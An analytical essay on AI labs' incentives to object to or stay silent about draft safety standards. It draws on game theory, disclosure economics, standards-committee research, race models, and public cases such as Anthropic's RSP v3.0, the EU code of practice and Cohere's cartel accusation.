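That probability must make a lab's expected gain the same whether it objects or stays silent, because otherwise the lab would always choose the better option. Let q be the chance that a lab stays silent. The chance that at least one of the other four labs objects is 1 − q⁴, so a silent lab's expected gain is 3 × (1 − q⁴). A lab that objects gains 1. Setting the two equal gives q⁴ = 2/3. Each lab therefore objects with probability 1 − (2/3)^(1/4), or about 10 percent, and the chance that all five stay silent is about 60 percent.

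The same calculation for other numbers of labs gives:

| Number of labs | Chance that a given lab objects | Chance that nobody objects |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 44% |
| 3 | 18% | 54% |
| 5 | 10% | 60% |
| 10 | 4% | 64% |
| 20 | 2% | 65% |

So inviting more labs to comment makes it less likely that anyone mentions the problem, although the chance of silence never rises above two-thirds in this example. Diekmann connects the result with "diffusion of responsibility", in which people are less likely to help in an emergency when others could do it. The psychologists Darley and Latané described this in 1968.

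The labs themselves also do badly. Each can expect to gain only 1, for a total of 5, whereas together they would gain 13 if one reliably objected. If the loss from objecting fell from 2 to 1, the chance that all five stay silent would drop from about 60 to 25 percent.

### Where the model fails

The model assumes the labs are identical, which they aren't. If the biology test would block one lab's next release, a fix might be worth 30 to that lab, and it would object even at the original cost of 4. The others could then safely wait for it to object. Diekmann (1993) extended the game to unequal players. For a real draft, whether one lab has a lot at stake may matter more than how many labs are involved.

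The labs also don't have to decide at the same time. *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie, 1994) found that players who can observe one another have to choose how long to wait before volunteering. In a consultation, labs might therefore wait until just before the deadline, when the drafters have little time to respond.

Dealing with each other repeatedly could make labs more or less willing to object. Labs that meet every few months in the Forum can take turns objecting, and they can refuse to object on behalf of a member that never does so itself. But the ill will from an objection can carry over into the next negotiation, which gives a lab more to lose by making the first objection.

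Drafters may ignore an objection from one company but listen if three raise it. If each lab that joins an objection makes it easier for others to join, a larger group of labs may even be more likely to object than a smaller one.

The labs may also want different things. A looser biology test could benefit a lab with a strong biology model and harm one that markets itself as cautious. The formula applies to both, since b is the value of the change to the lab, not the public. But each lab would then try to defeat the other's objection instead of waiting for the other to object.

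Finally, if Amodei is right about recruits, a lab that publicly calls a draft too weak might gain more in reputation than it loses in goodwill. A lab that finds the draft too strict gets no such benefit, so it has more reason to complain privately. Public objections could then make labs look keener on strict rules than they are. Testing this prediction would require access to the private objections.

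### Competitor clauses

A lab that accepts a strict safeguard also risks losing business to rivals that don't. Some labs limit this risk with a *competitor clause*, which lets a lab relax its safeguards if rivals release comparable models without them.

Under version 2 of its safety framework, from April 2025, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind was less specific in its February 2025 framework, writing that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

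These clauses make it easier for a lab to promise strict safeguards, because it knows it won't have to keep them while its rivals ignore them. But they also make the promise less dependable. One careless developer could allow several others to relax their safeguards, and labs may disagree about whether the condition has been met because they know little about each other's safeguards. OpenAI's clause requires it to stay above the rival's level, which limits how far it can lower its safeguards, while Google DeepMind's wording set no such limit.

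### How Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic could always revise that version, and had said it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments, but the policy's basic promise didn't depend on what competitors did.

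Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic presented some of these recommendations as commitments in the old policy. Anthropic now says it will work towards them but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

For models that could help a well-funded team develop new biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic's current policy recommends that the industry adopt safeguards strong enough that even such a team would be unlikely to get around them reliably or cause a catastrophe with a stolen model. But acting alone, Anthropic promises to extend its existing protections to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to such weapons and share its findings with policymakers. For simpler weapons, it expects to meet its recommendation to the industry.

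Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it supported was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

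Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and that a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. It cited a report by the research organization RAND that called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it said this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

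Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a prediction about a situation that Anthropic itself says "has not yet arisen".

The policy still contains some promises to delay, which depend on competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
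|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors that have or will soon have such a model can show strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed to do so |
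| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI had plausibly helped double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's argument is about the case where a close competitor has such a model and weak safeguards, but the policy contains no specific promise to delay in that case.

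Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop developing a dangerous model, but it says it would "strongly consider pausing" even in cases the table doesn't cover. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* therefore slightly overstated the change when it reported that Anthropic would not stop if a competitor had already released a model as good or better.

It also added approval and disclosure requirements for the competition argument. If Anthropic relies heavily on rivals' behaviour to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that can appoint four of the seven directors, must approve the risk report. In the report, Anthropic must compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It can redact confidential information from the public version.

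Version 3.0 also added public safety goals, which Anthropic grades itself on but doesn't treat as binding. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met one of them in October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its safeguards on biological weapons.

Critics objected both to the new policy and to how it replaced the old one. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it broke the old commitments. But he argues that people had relied on those commitments, and that abandoning them makes it harder for labs and governments to trust each other. In a second post, he calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time.

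He also cites the analyst Peter Wildeford, who says that if Anthropic didn't follow the rules it recommends to others, at least while it was ahead, it would be a sign that voluntary self-governance had largely failed. Anthropic does promise something close to following its own recommendations, but only for highly capable models and only while its lead is significant.

A company has good reason to replace a promise it doesn't expect to keep with one it does, because other labs and regulators then know what to plan for. But the critics are right that this has a drawback, since a lab deciding whether to accept a safeguard in return for Anthropic's promise now has to consider that Anthropic might revise that promise too.

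Anthropic's six-week training delay in November suggests it will sometimes slow down without waiting for its competitors. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using newly trained models to research future ones. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't check the delay, because Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one.

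## What an objection reveals to competitors

When a lab objects to a draft threshold, its competitors may learn something about its models. Economists call the loss a company suffers from such a disclosure a *proprietary cost*, and it is probably the hardest cost of an objection to estimate. Dye, in *Proprietary and nonproprietary disclosures*, defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of the company's cash flows. By this definition, a secret is proprietary only if someone could use it at the company's expense, as a rival might by bringing forward its own product launch.

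### What can leak

Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, considered which facts competitors could use if a lab disclosed them before training a model. The dates of a training run might tell competitors when the lab will release the model, and they could change their plans to release theirs first. The amount of computing power gives them an idea of the model's abilities and cost. A description of the training data might reveal a valuable dataset. A forecast of whether the model will approach a risk threshold would also help them guess how good it will be. Belfield thought labs were unlikely to mind naming their outside testers, because they publish those names after training anyway.

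Belfield was writing about deliberate disclosure, but an objection can give away some of the same facts by accident. Some hypothetical examples:

| Objection | What a rival might infer | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold is too low | The lab's next model will probably cross it | The lab thinks the threshold rests on poor science |
| The test flags harmless models | The lab has run the test and its own model scored high | The lab has read someone else's results |
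| Six months is too short to build the safeguards | The lab doesn't have them yet and plans a release soon | The lab's safety staff are busy with other work |
| Screening every answer costs too much | The lab's filter is slow or expensive | The lab is bargaining for a lighter rule |
| The rule shouldn't cover models that anyone can download | The lab plans to release such a model | The lab supports open research on principle |
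| The threshold is too high | The lab already has the safeguards, or won't need them for a while | The lab thinks the danger is greater than the drafters do |

Competitors can also combine an objection with other information. Belfield notes that computing power, data and training time together give a rough forecast of a model's abilities, and he suggests that governments check a lab's statements against one another. A competitor can do the same: if it has estimated the size of a lab's next model from public information about the lab's data centres, it may learn from the lab's objection to a particular threshold whether the estimate was about right.

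### Too strict or too lax

A lab that calls a threshold too strict gives competitors reason to suspect that its next model is about to cross it. A lab whose models are far below the threshold has less to gain from raising it, although it may still object if it expects to reach the threshold later or dislikes regulation in general.

An objection that a standard is too lax is harder to interpret. A lab may object because it already has strong safeguards and is confident in them. It may want to raise its rivals' costs, like the lab with the cheap filter in the earlier example. Or its models may be so far behind that a stricter rule wouldn't affect it for another year. The first and last explanations imply opposite things about the lab's abilities, so rivals can't learn much from the objection unless they know something else about the lab. If they already know that its models are among the best,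 they can rule out the last explanation, and they may conclude that good safeguards are cheaper than they thought.

A lab's reasons for objecting to a threshold probably reveal more to competitors than whether it calls the threshold too low or too high. A lab that says only that a threshold seems low reveals little. If it also reports its model's score on the test and says that novices who used the model still failed in the laboratory, competitors learn how capable the model is, which tests the lab has finished and perhaps how soon the model will be ready for release. But these details also make the objection much more useful to the drafters, who can check them and use them to work out a better threshold.

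### How much a rival learns

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how much an objection could reveal. Suppose Lab B wants to know whether Lab A's next model is near a threshold. Before the consultation, B puts the chance at 30 percent. It thinks there is a 50 percent chance that A would object if the model is near the threshold, and a 10 percent chance if it is far away. These numbers are illustrative.

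Imagine 100 labs like A. Of these, 30 are near the threshold, and 15 of them object. The other 70 are far away, and 7 of them object. That makes 22 objections, 15 of which come from labs near the threshold. So if A objects, B should raise its estimate from 0.30 to 15/22, or about 0.68. If A stays silent, it is one of 78 silent labs, of which 15 are near the threshold, and B should lower its estimate to 15/78, or about 0.19. Written as formulas:

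P(near | objection) = (0.30 × 0.50) / (0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.10) ≈ 0.68

P(near | silence) = (0.30 × 0.50) / (0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.90) ≈ 0.19

An objection changes B's estimate much more than silence does because objections are less common. B also has to guess how readily A objects, and its updated estimate depends heavily on that guess. The table keeps the starting estimate at 0.30 and varies the other inputs.

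| How labs behave | Chance of objecting if near | Chance of objecting if far | B's estimate after an objection | B's estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Labs far from the threshold often object too | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Labs near the threshold usually hide it | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Labs object equally often wherever they are | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
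| Labs near the threshold almost always object | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.02 |

A lab could avoid revealing its plans to rivals by objecting to almost every draft standard, whether or not the draft affects its next model. Rivals would then learn little from any one objection, but the drafters wouldn't learn much from it either. They could still read the lab's reasons, but they might not read them very carefully if the lab had found fault with each of the last ten drafts.

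A lab far from the threshold might also bluff by objecting, so that investors and recruits think its models are more advanced than they are. But the drafters may believe the lab and loosen a rule it wanted applied to its rivals, and the rivals may believe it and speed up their own work. The more labs bluff, the less anyone will believe later objections, including honest ones.

In practice, B has to estimate the probabilities in the table from little evidence. There are only a few frontier labs, they have commented on only a few drafts, and many of their comments are private or come from a trade association. B may therefore overreact to an objection or ignore one that should have worried it. A lab deciding whether to object has to consider what its rivals will believe, even if they have no good reason to.

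### Why silence isn't always bad news

If labs near a threshold have a reason to hide that, one might expect the others to say publicly that they are far from it, leaving only the labs near it silent. Economists call a process like this *unraveling*. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate 1981 papers, showed how it works when companies can prove what they know at no cost.

Suppose companies sell products whose quality ranges evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers pay what they expect the quality to be. If no company discloses anything, buyers pay 50. Every company above 50 would then earn more by proving its quality. Once those companies disclose, buyers realize the silent ones are all below 50 and average 25, so they pay them only 25. Now the companies between 25 and 50 want to disclose as well. This continues until only the worst company has no reason to disclose, and buyers take silence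 as a sign of the lowest quality.

Real companies keep plenty of information to themselves. In 1983, Robert Verrecchia explained this by arguing that disclosure can be costly, for instance because competitors learn from it. Suppose a company in the example loses 20 by disclosing. A company with a quality of 80 still discloses, since it gets 80 − 20 = 60, but a company with a quality of 30 would get only 10. Companies below 40 stay silent, so buyers pay 20 for their products, which is the average quality of that group. A company at exactly 40 gets 20 whether it discloses or not. Buyers still take silence as a bad sign, but they can no longer tell the worst company from a mediocre one. If the cost were 50 or more, no company would disclose.

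Ronald Dye gave a different reason for silence in 1985. Buyers may not know whether a company has any information, so companies with bad news can hide among those that have none. Suppose disclosure is free again, but a quarter of the companies haven't measured their quality and can't prove that they haven't. The dividing line is then at about 33. Half of the silent companies know that their quality is below 33, and the other half don't know their quality, which averages 50.

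Both explanations fit the labs fairly well. Verrecchia's disclosure cost is relevant because publishing a test result in enough detail to convince people may help competitors. Dye's uncertainty is also realistic because a lab may not have run a particular test yet, or may have run it without getting a clear answer. Anthropic said it often couldn't tell whether its models had crossed a threshold. If other labs have the same trouble, a silent lab may not know how close its models are to one.

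The labs differ from the sellers in the example in two ways. First, the theory is about claims that a company can prove, and many objections are only opinions. An objection backed by test results that an outside evaluator has confirmed is closer to a provable claim. Second, the buyers in the example all want high quality, whereas a lab has several audiences that want different things. News that a model is far below a dangerous threshold may relieve a regulator but disappoint an investor, since the model may also be behind its competitors. So some labs with weaker models have a reason to reassure regulators, some with stronger models have a reason to impress investors, and either kind of lab might stay silent.

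### When silence gives a lab away

*Pooling* means that companies in different situations behave alike, so observers can't tell them apart. Labs pool in silence when they have a reason to keep quiet that is unrelated to their models, such as waiting for another lab to object, as in the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that, because of this waiting, labs near the threshold object only 10 percent of the time and labs far from it only 2 percent. An objection would be just as revealing as in the original example, because labs near the threshold would still be five times as likely to object. But silence would lower a rival's estimate of the chance that a lab is near the threshold only from 0.30 to 0.28. A long list of clauses also helps labs pool, because nobody expects each lab to comment on all of them.

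Silence is more revealing when rivals expect a lab to speak. If four of five labs publish low scores on a biology test, people will wonder about the fifth. They may also notice when a lab that usually comments at length on biological risk says nothing about a new biology threshold. And if the drafters ask each lab to state in writing whether the threshold would affect a model it is developing, declining to answer strongly suggests that the answer is yes.

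In the last row of the table, labs near the threshold nearly always object, so silence lowers rivals' estimate of the probability that a lab is near the threshold to 0.02. A lab near the threshold that kept quiet would therefore mislead its rivals almost completely. But if many labs did this, rivals would stop treating silence as a sign that a lab was far from the threshold.

### What labs publish anyway

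Competitors learn less from an objection when the lab has already disclosed related information, and labs announce a good deal about their models. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that an unreleased model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. If OpenAI had objected to a draft cyber threshold the next day, its rivals would have learned little more about how close it was to that threshold. Suppose a rival already put the probability that OpenAI was close at 0.90 because of the announcement. With the probabilities from the original example, an objection would raise that estimate only to 0.98.

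When a lab announces that it "cannot rule out" that its model has crossed a threshold, this could mean that the model did very well in the tests, or that the tests were too weak to settle the question. The lab is warning regulators and the public, but it is also signaling to customers and investors that it may have an extraordinarily capable model. Some labs may therefore prefer to announce that they are close to a threshold rather than hide it, as long as they can choose the timing and wording.

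An objection could still hurt the lab that makes it, mainly because of timing. A lab may have to comment on a draft months before it plans to say anything about its next model, and a rival could use those months to adjust its own plans. Announcements also tend to omit the details that make an objection convincing, such as how much a safeguard slows the model down. An objection may reveal less to fellow members of the Frontier Model Forum, because they have already agreed to share information about dangerous capabilities, though not for use in designing products.

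Under the Seoul commitments, companies are supposed to be open, with an exception for sensitive commercial information. A company is supposed to weigh the harm that disclosure would do to its business against the benefit to everyone else, so sensitivity alone doesn't justify secrecy.

The exception doesn't define how much harm is too much, and it leaves the first judgment to the company, which has an obvious interest in the answer. Belfield thinks the public would benefit substantially if labs published a model's expected capability level before training it, and he argues that this would take little extra work because labs already have the information. But for most items on his list, he concludes only that someone must weigh the drawbacks against the benefits. The exception also concerns how companies carry out their commitments, and it doesn't require them to reveal which parts of a later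 draft standard they argued against.

### Do companies with secrets avoid standards committees?

If leaks were a serious problem, one might expect companies with a lot of valuable knowledge to stay away from standards committees. Economists have tested this in other industries, with mixed results.

*Explanatory factors for participation in formal standardization processes* (Blind, 2006) found that German companies were more likely to join standards bodies as their research intensity rose, but only up to a point, after which they became less likely to join. Blind's explanation is that a company needs some expertise to take part, but companies with a great deal of it expect to lose knowledge to the other members. This fits the data, but he inferred the fear of leaks from the pattern and didn't measure it.

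Blind and Thumm (2004), in *Interrelation between patenting and standardization strategies*, studied a small sample of European companies and found that those with more patents were less likely to join standard-setting. They thought this was because companies with a strong market position may be able to sell their products without the help of a standard. Baron, Li and Nasirov (2019), in *Why Do R&D-Intensive Firms Participate in Standards Organizations?*, report that the sample had 149 companies and showed no significant relationship between research intensity and joining.

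Blind, Lorenz and Rauber (2021), in *Drivers for companies' entry into standard-setting organizations*, later found the opposite for patents. They combined a German innovation survey with the committee records of DIN, the German standards institute, from 2010 to 2013. The records show when each company joined a committee, so the researchers could see what it was like beforehand. Companies that patented their innovations were more likely to join, as were those that had introduced new products. This design is better than comparing members and non-members at a single moment, because taking part in a committee may itself lead a company to file more patents.

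Baron and his co-authors used much more data, covering the membership of 191 standards organizations and the companies that spend the most on research worldwide. Overall, companies that spent more on research belonged to more of these organizations. But for companies without a strong patent position, higher research spending reduced participation. One explanation is that a patent protects an invention even after competitors have heard about it, so a company with patents risks less by discussing its work in committee meetings. Companies also join because they hope a standard will require their patented technology, a motive that has little to do with leaks.

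The negative result may be fragile. *Joining Standards Organizations* (Baron, Li and Nasirov, 2018), an earlier draft, followed 405 companies in electronics, telecommunications and related industries. When a company with many patents per employee raised its research spending by 10 percent, its memberships grew by about 1.6 percent on average. For the other companies, memberships still grew, but only by about 0.3 percent. Qualcomm, which patents heavily and is active in standards, has also helped to fund research at the centre where Baron worked. Qualcomm would presumably welcome the conclusion that patents encourage companies to take part, though its funding doesn't make the findings wrong.

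The companies without strong patents may be the better comparison for AI labs, since a patent can't protect a release date or a test score. But most of the leading labs have joined several shared frameworks, so the fear of leaks hasn't kept them out. That fear is more likely to affect what they say after they join, which membership records don't show.

### What companies learn in committees

Some companies do join committees partly to learn about others. In 2008, Blind and Mangelsdorf (2016), in *Motives to standardize*, surveyed German companies in electrical engineering and machinery, and 375 replied. Those that worked on standards rated twelve possible motives on a scale from −2 (low importance) to +2 (high importance). These are five of the average ratings:

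| Motive | Average rating | Rank of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Shape regulations to suit the industry | 1.18 | 1 |
| Get the company's own content into the standard | 0.82 | 2 |
| Gain a competitive advantage by knowing things early | 0.70 | 5 |
| Learn from undocumented committee discussions | 0.59 | 7 |
| Keep track of other companies' technical knowledge | 0.35 | 11 |

Learning from rivals was therefore a real motive but not a leading one. Companies that rated one of the last three motives highly tended to rate the other two highly as well, and these motives mattered more to research-intensive companies. This fits slightly poorly with the theory that such companies fear committees, although a company could easily want to learn its rivals' secrets while keeping its own. The ratings may also be too low, since some managers won't admit that they attend meetings to watch their competitors. Fewer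 than one in ten companies that received the questionnaire answered it.

Companies also seem to use what they hear. Baron and colleagues describe a study by Delcamp and Leiponen, who found that members of the same standards consortium were more likely to cite each other's patents. But companies in the same consortium often work on similar technology, so they might have cited each other anyway.

None of this evidence measures what competitors learn from an objection. The surveys and membership records show who takes part and why, and the patent citations reflect everything that members learned from one another. Researchers could test this directly by asking rivals how close they thought a lab was to a threshold before and after it objected, or by checking whether rivals changed their release dates. This would be difficult because there are so few labs and so many of the comments are private.

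### Is it dangerous for rivals to know?

Even if a leak hurts the lab that objected, it doesn't necessarily reduce safety. Several researchers have used models of technology races to study whether competitors take more risks when they know more about each other.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built an early model in which the best-performing team was certain to win. They found that a race between bitter rivals was more dangerous when the teams knew one another's capabilities. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager generalized the model by adding luck, which changed the result.

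Their model has two countries that want to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each starts with a research capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a country down, so its performance in the race is k = x − s. The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for both countries. Country 1 wins with probability:

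P(1 wins) = e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

The number m is the *decisiveness* of the race. If m is 1, a country with a performance lead of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time, so cutting safety to get slightly ahead gains it little. If m is 20, the same country wins 98 percent of the time, so even a small lead is extremely valuable.

When the countries learn each other's capabilities, they may find that one is far ahead. The other then has little hope of catching up, so the leader can be careful. If they find that they are nearly level, both cut safety to get ahead. In an extremely decisive race, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead in capability divided by the *enmity* between the countries, a number that measures how much a country minds a rival's successful use of the technology. If enmity is 0.9, a leader that is ahead by 0.45 chooses a safety level of 0.5. A leader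 that is ahead by only 0.09 chooses 0.1, and its victory has a 90 percent chance of ending in disaster.

Emery-Xu and his co-authors found that a race was more dangerous when the countries knew each other's capabilities than when each knew only its own, but only if the race was highly decisive. In the example they plotted, this happened once decisiveness, m, reached 6. In less decisive races, knowing each other's capabilities made the countries safer. It was safest, or at least no less safe, when neither country knew even its own capabilities, because neither could tell whether cutting corners would help.

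Whether this applies to the labs depends on how decisive their race is. Several labs now sell similar AI models, and a small lead doesn't win the whole market, which suggests that openness would make them more careful. But if the first lab to automate its own research would leave the others far behind, the race is much more decisive, and news that a rival is close could be dangerous. The race model also has just two competitors, who each choose a safety level only once, while real labs can change their safeguards as they learn more.

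Emery-Xu and colleagues give examples from the Cold War. After the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States saw that it was only slightly behind and sped up its own satellite programme. The American government believed it was far behind in long-range missiles, partly because the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's production. It built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. These examples illustrate the model rather than test it, but the second is a good argument against bluffing. A lab that exaggerated how close it was to a threshold could push its rivals into a race they wouldn't otherwise have run.

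Some evidence also counts against the idea that labs relax when they learn they are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, and, as the title indicates, those who fell behind were the ones who turned to unsafe development. People in an experiment don't have a lab's staff, investors or legal duties. But if labs respond in the same way, an objection that reveals a large lead could be as dangerous as one that reveals a close race.

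Leaks could also help labs that want to slow down together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies that have agreed to limit their pace but see each other's internal progress only after a delay. A longer delay lets a company get further ahead before its rivals notice and respond, which makes breaking the agreement more tempting. An objection that revealed a lab's progress a few months early would shorten that delay and make it easier for rivals to trust the agreement, though the lab might regret having said so much.

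## Refusals and objections that labs have made in public

In July 2025, Meta, Google and xAI each responded differently to the EU's code of practice. In September 2026, the Canadian developer Cohere accused the largest American labs of forming a cartel, and the heads of Meta and Nvidia reportedly helped to stall a plan for a new oversight body. Google and Meta did not join the Paris call that November.

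### Three responses to the EU code

The code has three chapters, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for every company that provides general-purpose models. The chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on risk tiers, is only for the few companies with the most advanced models.

Signing the EU code of practice is voluntary, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies with the AI Act. The Commission set no deadline, though it asked existing providers to sign before 1 August 2025, the day before the Act's duties for these models began to apply. It promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories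 released* that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

Meta refused to sign the EU's AI code on 18 July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote on LinkedIn that the code created "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and included measures "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). In a passage reproduced by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, he added that Meta shared other businesses' concerns about overreach. Cyber Daily reported his warning that the rules would "throttle" development. Meta had already complained that the Commission's work on AI models stifled innovation, as Kroet (2025) noted.

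Kaplan's complaint about scope is understandable, because the code is supposed to help companies comply with the law, and a company that signs a stricter code commits to more than the law requires. But he didn't name the measures that he thought went too far. His complaint about legal uncertainty is odder, because the Commission presents the code as the more certain way to comply. Perhaps he meant that vague wording would leave signatories unsure whether they were keeping their commitments. But a company that doesn't sign also faces uncertainty, since it has to guess which other ways of complying the regulator will accept.

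The Commission doesn't seem to have answered Kaplan point by point. It had already clarified that companies could opt out of individual chapters, according to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025), so Meta could have rejected only the parts it disliked, but it rejected every chapter. No other large American developer followed. OpenAI and Mistral had already said they would sign, and Microsoft signed later, after its president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that it probably would. In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, and Meta still wasn't one of them.

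A competitor could have learned very little about Meta's models from the company's refusal to follow the code, because Kaplan rejected the rules on severe risks together with those on copyright and transparency, which apply to weak and strong models alike. The refusal suggested that Meta would rather accept closer scrutiny than follow the code, but it didn't show which part Meta most wanted to avoid.

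xAI took up the option that Meta had passed over. On 31 July 2025 it announced that it would sign the safety and security chapter alone, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) recorded. xAI said it supported AI safety but thought other parts of the Act and the code would badly damage innovation, and that the copyright rules went too far. The fullest version of its statement is in Legal60's *Elon Musk’s xAI to sign European Union’s safety and security code*, a minor outlet. xAI's status hasn't changed. The Commission lists it for that one chapter and expects it to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on copyright and transparency.

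xAI signed the safety chapter, which suggests that it wasn't mainly worried about its next model crossing a capability threshold. But the chapter lets each signatory define its own risk tiers, so xAI didn't have to accept anyone else's threshold. xAI's objection to the copyright rules is weak evidence that it had a particular problem with copyright in its training data, because Google complained about the rules in the same week and signed them anyway.

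Google announced on 30 July 2025 that it would sign the EU AI Code of Practice, a day before xAI announced its own decision. Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company Alphabet, wrote the announcement, *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, according to Euronews (2025). He said the final text was closer to Europe's economic goals than the early drafts, but he warned that companies might develop and release fewer models in Europe if the rules strayed from the EU's existing copyright law, made approvals take longer or forced developers to "expose trade secrets".

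The phrase about trade secrets is the closest any of these companies came to naming a proprietary cost. Walker didn't say which requirement would expose which secret, which is understandable because a precise complaint would have told competitors where to look. But without that detail, outsiders can't judge whether he was right, and the AI Office could do little with the complaint unless Google had explained it privately.

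Google remains a full signatory. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the code consistently, and there they can keep arguing about what its wording requires. Meta gave up this influence by refusing to sign. Bertuzzi reported that the U.S. administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal shows that a company could decline, though the prospect of larger fines is a form of pressure.

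### Cohere's "cartel" accusation

Cohere signed the whole EU code. What it objected to, a year later, was the prospect of its largest competitors writing the rules.

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published his first essay on pacing the frontier. He proposed independent evaluators inside the labs, coordination between the leading labs on safety standards, and international cooperation. The next day Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, responded in *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, subtitled "AI Needs Evidenced Standards, Not A Cartel". He asked whether a few dominant Silicon Valley companies should set the world's safety standards while also deciding how fast the technology advances. He accused them of using fear to get competition rules relaxed in their favour.

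Gomez wrote that cyberattacks were getting cheaper faster than defences were improving, and he agreed that AI needs guardrails. "The dispute is over who writes them", he continued, and over who can take part and whose interests the rules protect.

Gomez supported this with two historical examples. In 1975 the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission needed reliable bond ratings for its rules on capital. It gave three rating firms official status and, he wrote, never published criteria that would let others earn it. The companies that issued the bonds paid for the ratings. By his account there were still only three such firms 25 years later, and they went on to give their highest rating to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis.

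In Gomez's other example, European carmakers obtained a broad exemption from competition law in 1985 by arguing that cars were complicated and safety-critical, so manufacturers needed to control who sold and repaired them. Gomez saw the same argument in the labs' request.

The car example fits the request for an exemption fairly well. The ratings example involves two problems, a closed list of approved evaluators and evaluators whose customers are the companies they grade. The White House accord, signed two weeks after Gomez's post, has no closed list, but it leaves each company to hire its own auditor. So a standard can have one of these problems without anything like a cartel.

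Gomez repeated his argument in Toronto on 15 September. He said that Amodei's call for looser antitrust restrictions should raise red flags, and that solutions should come from the public and governments in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). He also praised President Trump's opposition to self-regulation.

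None of the three labs seems to have answered Cohere directly. The closest they came was in their replies to Amodei's essay. Altman wrote that OpenAI supported a federal framework with common safety requirements but didn't need to wait for new laws or an antitrust exemption before starting work, according to Finance.ua's *Користувачі ChatGPT, Claude, Grok та Gemini подали позов проти розробників ШІ*. Amodei had acknowledged in the essay that coordination carried antitrust risks, and hoped the government would grant an exemption. Neither addressed who else would have a say.

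On the day Gomez spoke in Toronto, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026). Gomez was therefore right that a small group of labs was planning common rules. Whether that makes them a cartel is a legal question, and subscribers to the labs' chatbots have since sued over a version of it.

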